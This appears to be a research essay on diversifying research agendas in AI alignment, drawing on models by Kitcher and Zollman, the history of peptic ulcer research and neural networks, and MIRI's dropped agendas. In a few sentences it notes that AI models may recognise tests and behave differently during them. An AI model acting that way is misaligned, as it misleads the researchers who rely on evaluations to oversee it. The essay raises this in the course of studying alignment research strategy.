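All of this assumes that researchers choose their work with the prize in mind, but alignment researchers get most of their rewards long before a verdict. Even a little present credit can undo the effect of the prize. Suppose that each of the 100 chemists also gets some credit immediately, in proportion to the share of the field that works on the same method, since these are the people who read and cite their papers. With k = 0.05 and everyone on the favourite, this credit only has to be worth about 0.4 per cent of the prize to keep them all there. That is a large amount compared with the 0.6 per cent or so of the prize that each chemist can expect. The longer the payoff lag, the less the prize matters to someone choosing a job today, and the more easily present credit outweighs it.

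Credit available now could also draw researchers to neglected agendas. If colleagues reward originality more than agreement, the first people on a neglected agenda may get more attention than the 500th person on a popular one. Founding an agenda can make a researcher well known in alignment even if nobody can yet tell whether the agenda works. But this incentive is much weaker for the 15th person to join an agenda than for its founder.

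Kitcher considered a motive that might survive a long wait for results, which is the wish to be remembered as an early champion of the true theory. If two competing theories have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a community of 100 scientists with this motive settles into a 60 to 40 split, where each person's expected share of the credit is 1 per cent. This would be an excellent hedge however late the answer arrives, but it requires people to care about their reputation after they have retired or died, and that reputation doesn't give a young researcher an income.

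### How a well-informed field can go wrong

Kitcher's chemists know the odds from the start. Zollman (2007) studied scientists who have to learn them from experiments, and who only run experiments on the option they currently prefer. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain his model with doctors who are choosing between two drugs. The doctors know that drug A works half of the time. Drug B is new and works either slightly more often or slightly less often than A, but they don't know which. The simulation runs as follows:

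1. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that B is the better drug.
2. In each round, doctors whose belief is above 0.5 prescribe B 1,000 times, and the others prescribe A 1,000 times.
3. Each doctor looks at their own results and those of the doctors they are connected to, and revises their belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.
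4. The rounds continue until everyone prescribes A or everyone is almost certain that B is better.

B is in fact slightly better. It works 50.1 per cent of the time, and the doctors have to distinguish this from 49.9 per cent. By chance, about 46 per cent of the batches of 1,000 will have fewer than 500 successes, and each of those batches will be evidence against B.

Suppose a doctor is 52 per cent confident in B and sees a batch with 485 successes. Bayes' rule lowers this confidence to 49 per cent, so the doctor switches to A. Prescribing A produces no information about B, so the doctor will go back only if somebody they are connected to still prescribes B and gets good results. Once everyone has switched, nobody collects the evidence that would reveal the mistake, and the field stays with the worse drug permanently.

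Misleading results do more damage if everyone sees them. Zollman compared groups in which every doctor sees all the results with groups arranged in a circle, where each doctor sees only the results of two neighbours. The well-connected groups reached agreement faster, but they were more likely to agree on the wrong drug. In the circle, misleading results reached only a few doctors at a time, and somebody usually went on testing B long enough for its advantage to show.

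In a 2010 version, the doctors' beliefs also vary in firmness. Two numbers, α and β, describe a doctor's initial opinion of a drug. After s successes in n trials, the doctor's estimate of how often the drug works is

(α + s) / (α + β + n)

Two doctors who both start by estimating a drug's success rate at 50 per cent can react very differently to the same evidence. If the drug works 400 times in 1,000, a doctor whose beta prior has α = β = 2 lowers the estimate to 40 per cent, while one whose prior has α = β = 2,000 lowers it only to 48 per cent.

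According to *Communication and Diversity*, firm beliefs protected well-connected groups because stubborn members continued to test B after a run of bad luck. Seeing few of each other's results also helped on its own, but when members were stubborn and saw few results, they failed to agree on the better option.

The aim, on this account, is transient diversity, a variety of approaches that lasts long enough for researchers to test them and then gives way to agreement. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues the same for groups in general. Many known ways to help a team solve problems, including inertia in its members and noise in their communication, seem to work by delaying consensus.

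### How often less communication helps

Several philosophers have taken Zollman's result as a reason to think that scientists might do better if they heard less about each other's work. Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulations with a much wider range of settings, at least 10,000 times for each, and found that the effect appears only when the problem is very hard because there are few researchers, little data in each round and two options that are almost equally good.

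With 10 doctors and 1,000 trials each per round, the difference between the circle and the fully connected group was less than 2 percentage points when B worked 51 per cent of the time. The difference disappeared at 52.5 per cent. Larger groups also gained less from the circle. With 100 doctors and B at its original 50.1 per cent, the fully connected group chose correctly in 99.12 per cent of runs and the circle in 100 per cent, but the connected group took 20 rounds on average and the circle took 1,977. If each round lasted a month, the connected group would need less than two years and the circle about 165. A field with a deadline should not accept this delay to gain less than one percentage point.

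Rosenstock and colleagues never found the opposite effect in this type of model, but they did in a related one, in which scientists sometimes try the option they think is worse. When the scientists did this often enough, the connected groups did better, because they no longer needed isolation to keep testing both options. This effect also faded as the better option became easier to recognise.

Alignment research resembles the narrow range of cases in which limited communication helps in Zollman's model, because most agendas have few people, evidence is scarce, and it is hard to tell which approach is better. But the model also assumes that every batch of results is unbiased, so a group that collects enough evidence will find the truth. An alignment researcher's early results may be biased as well as noisy, for example when an AI model behaves well because it has recognised a test. Keeping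 such results from half the field would protect that half from the bias, but it would not help anyone discover it.

Late results also make permanent disagreement more likely. A modestly stubborn researcher (α = β = 20) who sees one informative result a year will still think, after ten failures in a row, that the method works 40 per cent of the time. In a field like this, people will continue to disagree whether or not they share their results, and the main danger is that the diversity never ends. The field could still concentrate its staff on one agenda for reasons the model leaves out, such as commercial demand.

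The model also gives each option a fixed success rate, but the success rates of real methods change. According to the slides in *Communication and Diversity*, a new technique may become more useful as scientists learn to apply it and computers improve, then less useful as scientists run out of easy applications. The early results of a two-year-old agenda may therefore reflect its age rather than its potential. This is a better argument for patience than the risk of unlucky data, and it applies however freely people communicate.

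### The case of peptic ulcers

Zollman's main historical example is the search for the cause of peptic ulcers. In 2005 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren received a Nobel Prize for discovering *Helicobacter pylori*, the bacterium that causes most peptic ulcers. The idea that bacteria cause ulcers was by then about 130 years old. The main rival hypothesis was that excess stomach acid causes them.

On the usual account, the field dropped the hypothesis that bacteria cause ulcers because of one study. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people. His staining method was unsuitable for detecting the bacteria that cause ulcers. But the study was large, its author was eminent and the result spread quickly, so researchers worked on acid for the next three decades. The authorities fined a Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, for treating ulcers with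 antibiotics. If Palmer's result had spread more slowly, or if the bacterial hypothesis had had a few dogmatic defenders, somebody might have found the cause much earlier.

Although the story fits the model very well, researchers had largely abandoned the bacterial hypothesis before Palmer published anything about it. For *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) searched the medical database PubMed for English-language papers on the causes of peptic ulcers from 1943 to 1953, the decade before Palmer's study, and analysed the text of the 162 they could obtain. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and three of those merely listed them among many others. The letters "acid" appeared in 145.

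Radomski and colleagues describe several other reasons for the decline. Early bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, and others could not replicate their findings. One of these bacteriologists, Edward Rosenow, thought the infection started in places such as the teeth and tonsils and recommended removing the source, which was dangerous and often impossible. From 1943 surgeons could treat ulcers by cutting the vagus nerve, which controls acid secretion, and this seemed to work. The number of ulcers among soldiers in the Second World War also persuaded many doctors that stress was to blame. By 1950 most researchers were weighing a list of contributing causes rather than choosing between acid and bacteria, which is how the usual account describes the debate.

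The study covers only papers in English, most of them American, and PubMed's records for those years are patchy. Software rather than people had indexed 80 of the 186 entries that the search returned, so the search may have missed some papers on bacteria. The citation data were too sparse to show how many people cited Palmer. He may have discouraged a few who would otherwise have returned to the idea, but the field already had very little diversity for him to reduce, with only four passing mentions of the idea in 162 papers.

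Losing this example is a problem for the argument, because there is no obvious replacement. A good replacement would be a community that pursued the better theory and then dropped it, mainly because misleading results had spread widely. Radomski and colleagues doubt that such cases are common. When researchers publish a wrong result prominently, more people see it, but more can also criticise it, and the usual outcome is a controversy in which both sides continue their research. In Palmer's case, a 1940 paper by Freedberg and Barron had already warned about the staining method, and Palmer cited it.

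The revised history still supports hedging, though it is no longer much evidence about communication. Almost no one worked on a fruitful line of research for decades, and Radomski and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that the evidence available in the 1950s was enough to justify pursuing it. Researchers gradually moved to treatments that helped patients, without any single result driving them away, and because the treatments helped, they had little reason to ask whether they had found the cause. Alignment researchers at AI companies are in a similar position, since their methods make current models more useful whether or not they will work on much more capable ones.

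### Keeping a second option alive

A field that wants transient diversity has better options than secrecy. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that hiding results is a strange response to a shortage of data. They prefer that some researchers keep investigating the less promising theory while seeing everyone else's results, and that the field set stricter standards of evidence for accepting or rejecting a theory. The few researchers who stubbornly kept working on neural networks when most of AI had given up on them are an example of the first approach.

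Funders can diversify a field deliberately, without relying on stubborn researchers, by putting most of their money into the leading agenda and reserving a small share for its rivals. They can change the proportions as evidence comes in. Some people must be willing to work on the weaker agenda, but they don't have to believe in it. Because retraining is slow, long grants to the same groups make more sense than moving people back and forth. Where reviewers can't agree, a lottery weighted towards the stronger proposals would preserve some variety.

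Temporary isolation is useful when several teams are studying the same data. The Event Horizon Telescope project, which produced the first picture of a black hole, had four teams construct images separately before comparing them. Their agreement was stronger evidence because none of them had seen the others' images. Alignment researchers could do the same with a new model by having several groups assess its behaviour independently and then publish together. This would delay the results by weeks or months, but everyone would still get all of them.

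Researchers who believe in an agenda will probably work harder on it and stay longer than people paid to pursue it as a dissenting view, which matters when results are ten years away. But they are also likely to read ambiguous results as encouraging, and in a small agenda there may be nobody else who understands the work well enough to disagree. A funder that relies on committed researchers to maintain its hedge therefore needs someone outside each agenda to judge its progress, and should start training that person well before the grant comes up for renewal.

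## Neural networks through the AI winters

Neural networks are the usual example of a minority approach that eventually won. A neural network is a machine or program made of many simple units, joined by connections whose strengths, called weights, can change. A training procedure runs the network on examples and adjusts the weights until it gives the right answers. Its main rival for most of the history of AI was symbolic AI, in which programmers instead write down facts and rules and a computer reasons with them. Neural networks attracted money and people around 1960, lost most of both within a decade, recovered in the late 1980s, faded again and have dominated AI since 2012. Each time, funders and researchers had to decide how much effort to put into them with much less evidence than people have now.

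### The Navy's perceptron

In July 1958 Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, and the Office of Naval Research, which funded his work, presented his perceptron to the press. It was still only a simulation running on the US Weather Bureau's computer. In a test with 100 squares, it correctly classified 97 as being on the left or the right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine eventually to walk, talk and "be conscious of its existence".

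Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, used interviews with researchers and funders to reconstruct what happened next. Rosenblatt's group built a machine with 400 light sensors and 512 adjustable weights. It filled a room, because each weight needed its own electric motor. An output unit added up its weighted inputs and fired if the total reached a threshold. With two inputs x₁ and x₂, weights w₁ and w₂ and a threshold θ, it fires if

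w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ ≥ θ

The training rule raises the weights on a unit's active inputs when the unit should have fired but didn't, and lowers them when it fired but shouldn't have. In 1960 Rosenblatt proved that this procedure always reaches correct weights in a finite number of steps, if such weights exist.

For some very simple tasks, no suitable weights exist. Suppose a unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, with weights w₁ and w₂, and fires when their weighted sum reaches a threshold θ. If it should fire when exactly one input is 1, then w₁ and w₂ must each be at least θ, and θ must be above zero so that the unit stays silent when both inputs are 0. But then w₁ + w₂ is also above θ, so the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are 1. J. K. Hawkins discussed this example in a 1961 review article. A second layer of adjustable weights solves the problem, but nobody had a reliable way to train two layers.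 Rosenblatt listed how to train them among fifteen open problems in 1962.

The sums involved were small. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at ONR, recalled that it had $40,000 or $50,000 to offer when ARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions. ARPA provided about 75 per cent of American AI funding in the ten years from 1964, and it concentrated on symbolic AI at a few universities. One of Rosenblatt's colleagues remembered his grants as totalling hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, so Denicoff may have been thinking of single grants, or only of the perceptron. (Rosenblatt was also studying memory in rats.)

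Two other American groups were trying to train networks with several layers, and by 1966 both had stopped. At Stanford University, Bernard Widrow's group had devised a training rule for one layer. Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded" with more layers. The one-layer rule worked very well for cleaning up antenna signals, so he moved to that, and modems and telephone echo cancellers later used versions of the rule. At about the same time, the group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) ran out of money and ideas. It hired a symbolic AI researcher to teach its members the programming language LISP, and after more than a year of persuasion it obtained ARPA money for a mobile robot.

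Both pivots look reasonable. Each group had spent several years on the central problem without solving it and had something more promising to do.

### Minsky and Papert's book

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two leading symbolic AI researchers at MIT, began a detailed study of the perceptron's limits in about 1963 and published it in 1969 as *Perceptrons*. They partly wanted to influence research funding. Minsky told Olazaran that neural network researchers "were trying to get money to build bigger machines" even though the existing ones didn't seem promising.

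Minsky and Papert proved that one-layer perceptrons of reasonable size cannot do certain tasks, such as telling whether a figure is in one piece, which an ordinary computer program could do easily. They had no proof about networks with more layers, only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and they called testing that judgement an important research problem. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that the abilities of such networks were still mostly unexplored.

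Widrow and the SRI group had left the field years before Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* came out in 1969, and Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before then. These dates don't fit very well with the usual account that the book killed the field. But Minsky had published similar criticisms in 1961, and his arguments were well known long before the book came out, so they may have helped to turn funders away.

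*A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) argues that people came to believe Minsky and Papert had refuted the whole neural network approach because symbolic AI had risen as an institution with its own funding and authority. This seems right as far as the proofs go, since they did not cover the multilayer networks that mattered. But people also had evidence from outside the book, because three able groups with every reason to make multilayer networks work had failed to train them. In 1969 those failures justified putting most of the money elsewhere, but they were a weak reason to put almost nothing into neural networks.

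Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons, and was planning one that could see, hear and speak when he died in a sailing accident in 1971. By then Congress had told the Pentagon to support only research with a direct military use, and the head of his division at Cornell University said Rosenblatt's grants had "melted like summer snow".

### A growing field without neural networks

In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, a 2023 column for the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh disputes the common description of 1974 to 1980 as the first "AI winter", a period when disappointed funders abandoned AI. In Britain, a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill did lead to cuts in 1973, and in the same year Congress restricted ARPA to military work. A few famous laboratories suffered. But the main American association of AI researchers grew from 1,241 members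 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership is an imperfect measure because joining is cheap, but this growth is hard to reconcile with a collapse.

If Haigh is right that AI was growing in the 1970s, a general shortage of money doesn't explain why neural networks nearly disappeared in that decade. The field's leaders and funders had committed to the symbolic approach. In another column, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Haigh found that the major AI textbooks of the time dealt only with symbolic methods. In her 1983 textbook, Elaine Rich dismissed networks in two sentences, on the grounds that no attempt to train one from a random start had succeeded.

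The evidence for symbolic AI also looked better than it was. Its showpiece was SHRDLU, a 1971 program that answered questions in fluent English about toy blocks on a table. Researchers hoped to extend its methods to ordinary conversation, but the methods didn't work there. Its creator, Terry Winograd, later said that he had carefully scripted the dialogue used to demonstrate it. A funder comparing demonstrations in the 1970s would have chosen symbolic AI over neural networks.

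A few people kept working on neural networks, including Stephen Grossberg, who worked at MIT until 1975. Others studied related problems in engineering and psychology departments, where AI researchers' opinions mattered less.

### Backpropagation and DARPA's trial

The training problem had a solution. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper in Nature on backpropagation, which trains a network with any number of layers:

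1. Feed an example through the network and measure how far its output is from the right answer.
2. Work backwards from the output, layer by layer, and calculate how much a small change in each weight would change the error.
3. Move every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat with more examples.

The second step fails with a perceptron's units. Their output jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, so a small change in a weight usually doesn't change the output. Rumelhart and his colleagues used units whose output rises smoothly. Their method otherwise generalised the rule that Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff had published in 1960.

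Researchers came back quickly. By one count that Olazaran cites, the field grew from 200 people to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. Widrow attended a small conference in 1986, where nobody recognised him until he introduced himself. Two years later he was president of the new International Neural Network Society.

He also directed a study for DARPA, as ARPA was now called, which led in 1988 to a proposal for an eight-year programme costing $390 million. DARPA approved $33 million for 28 months, or about $14 million a year instead of the proposed $49 million. One aim was to compare neural networks directly with symbolic AI and other methods on tasks such as recognising speech. Craig Fields, the agency's deputy director of research, called the programme a gamble. It rested on the belief that large networks would do well on large problems even though small networks did little on small problems,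 and he admitted that the theory wasn't good enough to support that belief.

Fields turned out to be right, but about twenty years too early for a 28-month programme to confirm it. DARPA's decision still seems sensible given what it knew at the time. It paid for a direct comparison first and could have expanded the programme if the networks had performed better.

The wider market for AI collapsed around this time. The 1980s boom had been in expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist by applying hundreds of hand-written rules, but most companies found them too hard to maintain. Haigh describes what followed in a third column, *Between the Booms*. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and fell until about 1999. Neural networks were briefly fashionable in the mid-1990s but remained marginal until the 2010s.

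Neural networks had one clear commercial success in this period. Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, had worked on reading handwritten digits since the mid-1980s, using examples from the US Postal Service. In 1996 its networks went into machines that read cheques. This proved that the method worked, but only for a task with ten possible answers and plenty of examples.

### CIFAR and ImageNet

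The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) supported Hinton long before neural networks were popular. According to CIFAR's *40 years*, he was in the first cohort of its first programme, on AI and robotics, which began in 1983. He moved to Canada in 1987, partly because CIFAR offered him a fellowship and partly because he objected to American computer scientists' role in President Reagan's missile defence plans.

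In 2004 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others proposed a CIFAR programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception (CIFAR, 2024). Farrow (2019) says in *Turing Award honours CIFAR’s ‘pioneers of AI’* that the programme brought together Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, who had worked on the cheque reader at Bell Labs. It is unclear how much CIFAR spent. Members had university posts, so CIFAR presumably didn't pay most of their salaries, and the total was probably tiny compared with the government programmes of the 1980s.

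The case for the programme in 2004 consisted of the digit reader, some other modest results and the example of the brain. Most AI researchers were sceptical. Five years later Hinton and two students spent a few months at Microsoft and matched a speech recogniser that the company had worked on for more than a decade.

The result that convinced almost everyone came in 2012. The organisers of ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs, ran a yearly competition in which programs had to name what was in a picture. Hinton's students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered AlexNet, a neural network they had trained on two graphics cards made for video games. With five guesses per picture, AlexNet missed the right answer about 15 per cent of the time, compared with about 26 per cent for the runner-up. Specialists had refined some of the competing programs for years. Investors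 and researchers moved to neural networks almost at once.

### If the field had committed in 1970

In *The Long Game of Research*, Moshe Vardi, a former editor of *Communications of the ACM*, draws the usual lesson from this history, that research takes patience and endurance. He recalls a meeting where managers doubted a colleague's pioneering work because two years had passed without a clear result. The lesson would be much stronger if more patience in 1970 had brought the results of 2012 forward by decades.

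The pseudonymous writer gwern, in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, thinks it could not have done so. On this account, neural networks learn almost everything from data, so they do badly when computers are weak and data are scarce. At that stage, researchers get better results by building their own knowledge into a program. Networks then look useless and get no funding, which makes them look even worse. This cycle ends only when computing is so cheap that people can afford many failed experiments with almost no funding.

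A rough calculation supports this. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, it doubles 21 times between 1970 and 2012, an increase of about two million times. A funder who multiplied the budget by ten would gain a little over three doublings, or about seven years. Raising a grant from $50,000 to $1 million would gain about nine years. So even if ARPA had spent its symbolic AI money on neural networks, researchers would have had roughly the computing power in 1970 that a $50,000 grant could buy in 1979.

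One contributor to an online discussion of *The Perceptron Controversy* makes the same point about chips. Early computers reused a small, expensive piece of silicon for every operation, but a network running in parallel needs far more silicon. Special boards for perceptrons were possible but would have been very expensive.

Data were scarce too. When IBM began training speech recognisers on large amounts of text in the 1970s, there was no web to collect it from. Its best source was 100 million words of legal documents that it had transcribed while defending itself in an antitrust case.

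Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, called this kind of luck a "hardware lottery" in a 2020 essay of that name. A research idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. Symbolic AI suited the computers of the 1970s, which followed one instruction after another. Companies developed graphics cards for video games, but the cards also suit neural networks because they do thousands of simple multiplications at once.

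However, the hardware a field gets depends partly on what it has committed to. In the 1980s, two MIT spinoffs sold expensive workstations with processors designed for LISP, the main language of symbolic AI. Nobody built comparable machines for neural networks in the 1970s because there was no market for them. A field committed to neural networks would have created some demand, though surely less than video games did.

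IBM's speech project suggests what a rich and patient funder could achieve with a method that needed a lot of data and computing. By 1984 its system could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. Ordinary personal computers could transcribe continuous speech by the end of the 1990s, so IBM had shown that the method worked perhaps fifteen years before many people could use it. This was valuable, because by about 1992 statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules in most research on language. A similar commitment to neural networks might have produced an early demonstration that persuaded others to join.

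Lack of attention also seems to have delayed the methods themselves. Paul Werbos described the core of backpropagation in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but hardly anybody took it up for a decade. The networks in the 1986 paper were small, and a well-equipped laboratory could probably have run them in the 1970s. gwern argues that earlier backpropagation would have made little difference, since nobody could have run a network large enough to be impressive. But gwern concedes that researchers with the right techniques could have built impressive prototypes on existing supercomputers quite a few years earlier. They didn't know those techniques because finding them took many failed attempts, and nobody would pay to run those on a supercomputer.

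A full commitment in 1970 might have brought backpropagation forward by about ten years and a result like AlexNet's by less. But it would have been a bad way to spend most of the field's money, because researchers would have produced few results for fifteen years or more, and Congress wanted military uses much sooner. A few extra grants would probably have achieved most of what was possible, since progress in the 1970s depended more on somebody finding and publicising a training method than on large machines.

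### If everyone had stopped

If the last few researchers had also given up in 1970, backpropagation would probably have appeared anyway, since several people found versions of it independently, including Werbos in the 1970s and LeCun and David Parker in the mid-1980s. Engineers would also have kept the idea of adjusting weights to reduce an error, because telephone equipment used Widrow's rule throughout this period.

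By the 2000s cheap graphics cards had made the approach easy to rediscover. Hinton led one group in Toronto and Jürgen Schmidhuber led another in Switzerland, and neural networks won other competitions, such as one for recognising traffic signs. If CIFAR had rejected the 2004 proposal, somebody would most likely have obtained a similar result within a few years of 2012.

The delay could have been longer if the researchers had left the field when the research programme ended. Hinton's students took his methods to Google, and two of them built AlexNet. They had learned from Hinton, who had worked on networks for decades and knew many tricks that weren't in any textbook. The small group that stayed kept using this knowledge and passed it on, so many newcomers could start work as soon as the evidence arrived.

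Neural networks therefore probably succeeded years earlier because a few people persisted, but they would likely have succeeded eventually without them. That persistence was still an excellent investment, because it took few resources and having such an important technology even one year earlier is worth a great deal.

### Long commitments that did not pay off

Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, points out that AI insiders have written most of the histories of the field. Insiders tend to explain how the present came about, so they give more space to the approach that won. This produces survivorship bias. People remember Hinton's persistence with neural networks, like du Toit's with continental drift, because he turned out to be right.

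Japan's Fifth Generation project was the most famous commitment of the 1980s. The government began it in 1982 as a ten-year plan to build computers that would reason by logic and converse in ordinary language, and spent roughly $400 million. Engineers built working parallel computers for logic programs, but cheaper general-purpose machines soon caught up with them, and almost nobody bought the technology. Adjusted for inflation, the same money would have paid for around 2,000 yearly grants of the size ONR offered in the 1960s.

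The project also led other governments to make similar bets. Edward Feigenbaum, a leading developer of expert systems, warned Americans that Japan would overtake them unless they invested heavily. Britain started the Alvey project, Europe started ESPRIT, and in 1983 DARPA began a large programme on the assumption that expert systems and computer vision were nearly ready for military use. By the end of 1987 DARPA had abandoned its main demonstration, a self-driving vehicle. Several governments relied on much the same assumptions about hand-written knowledge, so the world's AI funding was less diversified than the number of national programmes suggests.

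Cyc is a better match for the story of neural networks, because its founder, Douglas Lenat, never gave up. He thought AI lacked common sense, and that people would have to type it in. He estimated that after about 2,000 person-years of work, Cyc would contain enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading. He began in the early 1980s at a research consortium of American companies. Haigh says the project had 400 researchers and more than $500 million, but these may well be figures for the whole consortium, since 400 people would have completed 2,000 person-years of work in five years. In 1994 Cyc moved to a private company, which still develops and licenses it. It has about 30 million rules but never became able to teach itself.

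In 1990, Lenat and Hinton would have looked fairly similar to an outsider. Each had an unusual theory of what AI was missing, a reason why small systems wouldn't bear it out, and an expectation that larger ones would. If anything, Lenat had the more definite plan. A funder who backed researchers for their persistence would have funded both.

A fairer test of persistence starts from a list made before the results were known. In a 1996 AI textbook, the philosopher Andy Clark named three main approaches: symbolic AI, neural networks and artificial life (a group of methods inspired by evolution and insects). By 2012, neural networks were about to dominate the field. Artificial life had faded as a discipline, though one of the robot builders Clark would have included in it had sold millions of robot vacuum cleaners. Symbolic AI survived in a much smaller role than its founders had expected. One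 great success in three is a good record, but these approaches were already prominent enough to appear in a textbook. The share must be far lower among all the ideas that somebody has pursued for thirty years.

Many small, long-lived research efforts can be worth funding even if few succeed, because neural networks have been worth vastly more than many such efforts would cost. Karnofsky makes a similar argument for hits-based giving. This reasoning does not support a project like the Fifth Generation, which spent a large sum on a single effort.

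### Likenesses and differences to alignment

Several alignment agendas are in roughly the position of neural networks in 1975. CORAL, the tiny group behind the learning-theoretic agenda, costs about as little as Rosenblatt's early work did. Closing small groups like this saves very little money, and they may be able to preserve the knowledge needed to expand an agenda later, as Hinton's did. In alignment now, as in AI then, the leading approach also attracts people because it has more to show.

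Neural networks had benchmarks that could show whether they worked. Anyone could count how many photographs AlexNet labelled correctly, and the contest organisers withheld the test answers from contestants, so sceptics could accept the result without understanding the network or trusting Hinton. A small alignment group that had found the right method might have no such way to prove it, because models can recognise tests and may behave differently during them. Without a public result like AlexNet's, other researchers would have little reason to adopt the method, and a hedge is much less useful if nobody can tell when to switch to it.

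The early evidence about neural networks was also wrong in a safer way than evidence about alignment might be. Small networks made the approach look worse than it was, which caused delay. In alignment, the more worrying possibility is that methods look better on today's models than they will on stronger ones, and developers could then rely on them and discover the mistake too late.

Finally, neural networks had no deadline. They took 54 years to go from Rosenblatt's press conference to ImageNet, and the delay didn't make them any less useful. For most of that time the neglected researchers could wait, because the computer industry was making their experiments cheaper every year. Cheaper computing helps alignment researchers too, but it also helps the companies building the systems that alignment research is supposed to make safe. If an alignment agenda needs even half as long, keeping a handful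 of people on it probably won't be enough.

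## Alignment agendas that were dropped or redirected

Unlike Hinton, some alignment researchers have given up agendas they once thought the most promising. Two well-documented cases are the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, and OpenAI's Superalignment team, which lasted less than a year.

### MIRI's mathematical work

MIRI has changed its strategy several times. According to Malo Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. From about 2006 it mostly built communities of people interested in AI risks, and in 2013 it made a mathematical agenda called agent foundations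 its main focus.

The simplest mathematical models of an agent place it outside its environment, like a chess player looking down at the board. A real AI is part of the world it reasons about. It is smaller than that world, has to reason about itself, and may have parts that pursue conflicting goals. MIRI's researchers wanted a theory of agents like this. One of their results, logical induction, describes how a reasoner can assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them.

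MIRI's researchers didn't expect engineers to use such results directly. MIRI's *2018 Update*, which several staff members wrote in the name of the executive director, Nate Soares, called the aim "deconfusion", meaning the ability to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense. Developers of later systems could then see the alignment problem clearly.

### The private programme

In 2017 MIRI started a second programme to look for an alternative to gradient descent, the method of small error-reducing adjustments that trains nearly all neural networks. Its researchers wanted methods that people could understand and direct from the start, and they wrote software to test their ideas. Engineers could contribute to this work, whereas agent foundations had needed an unusual kind of mathematician.

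MIRI described the change as exploring several research programmes at once, and it kept agent foundations going. This hedged across methods more than across assumptions. Agent foundations and the new work both assumed that an advanced system built on the principles of current ones would be too opaque to align, so both were largely unnecessary if that assumption is wrong. Soares wrote that people who weren't excited about logical induction probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either.

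MIRI also stopped publishing most of its results. Under the new policy, a result stayed inside the organisation unless somebody made a specific decision to release it. Soares gave several reasons:

- MIRI was in a hurry, and explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders takes time.
- Insights about alignment might also help people build more capable AI, and it is hard to predict which ones would.
- Researchers had been holding back from ideas that might turn out to be dangerous, and said they thought more freely in closed meetings.

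He also expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, get less feedback, and do less to help researchers elsewhere. Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved their money. On balance, he expected the policy to speed up research significantly.

At the time, nobody on the new programme expected it to end soon, and some hoped it would lead to ways of addressing every basic alignment problem. Soares acknowledged that the evidence of progress was mostly abstract argument, with only weak support from working demonstrations.

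### What MIRI concluded in 2020

Two years later Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed". He explained in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that he meant neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether the team had carried out the plan badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed.

MIRI stopped the work partly because it might not produce results before the first AI systems with human-level general ability arrived. Soares thought that if work was going slowly enough, researchers would do better to give it up and try something with a real chance of affecting those systems. But MIRI's leaders had no better agenda to move to, since they remained pessimistic about most of the alternatives.

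Lack of money doesn't explain the decision. MIRI spent just over $7.4 million in 2020, and Open Philanthropy alone gave it $4.38 million that year, so the secrecy had evidently not driven funders away.

Some of MIRI's staff left, some tried to rescue its main programme, and others moved on to different experiments. MIRI considered hosting more varied projects, or committing to a completely new approach if it found a good one. Its smaller public projects continued, including infra-Bayesianism, a framework by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel for reasoners whose hypotheses may all be false. Infra-Bayesianism is part of the learning-theoretic agenda, which CORAL now pursues, so it has outlasted MIRI's main programme.

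### From research to policy

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan, and in 2023 it turned to policy and communication. It now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. According to Bourgon, the main reasons were that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of the staff had expected, and that politicians and the public took the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had thought they would. In a poll that autumn, the median estimate among MIRI researchers was that human-level general AI was nine years away.

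In a note to Bourgon's post, one staff member disagreed with the new priorities. They thought MIRI still had the most to offer through research over the medium and long term, and that it should produce technical work to support regulation.

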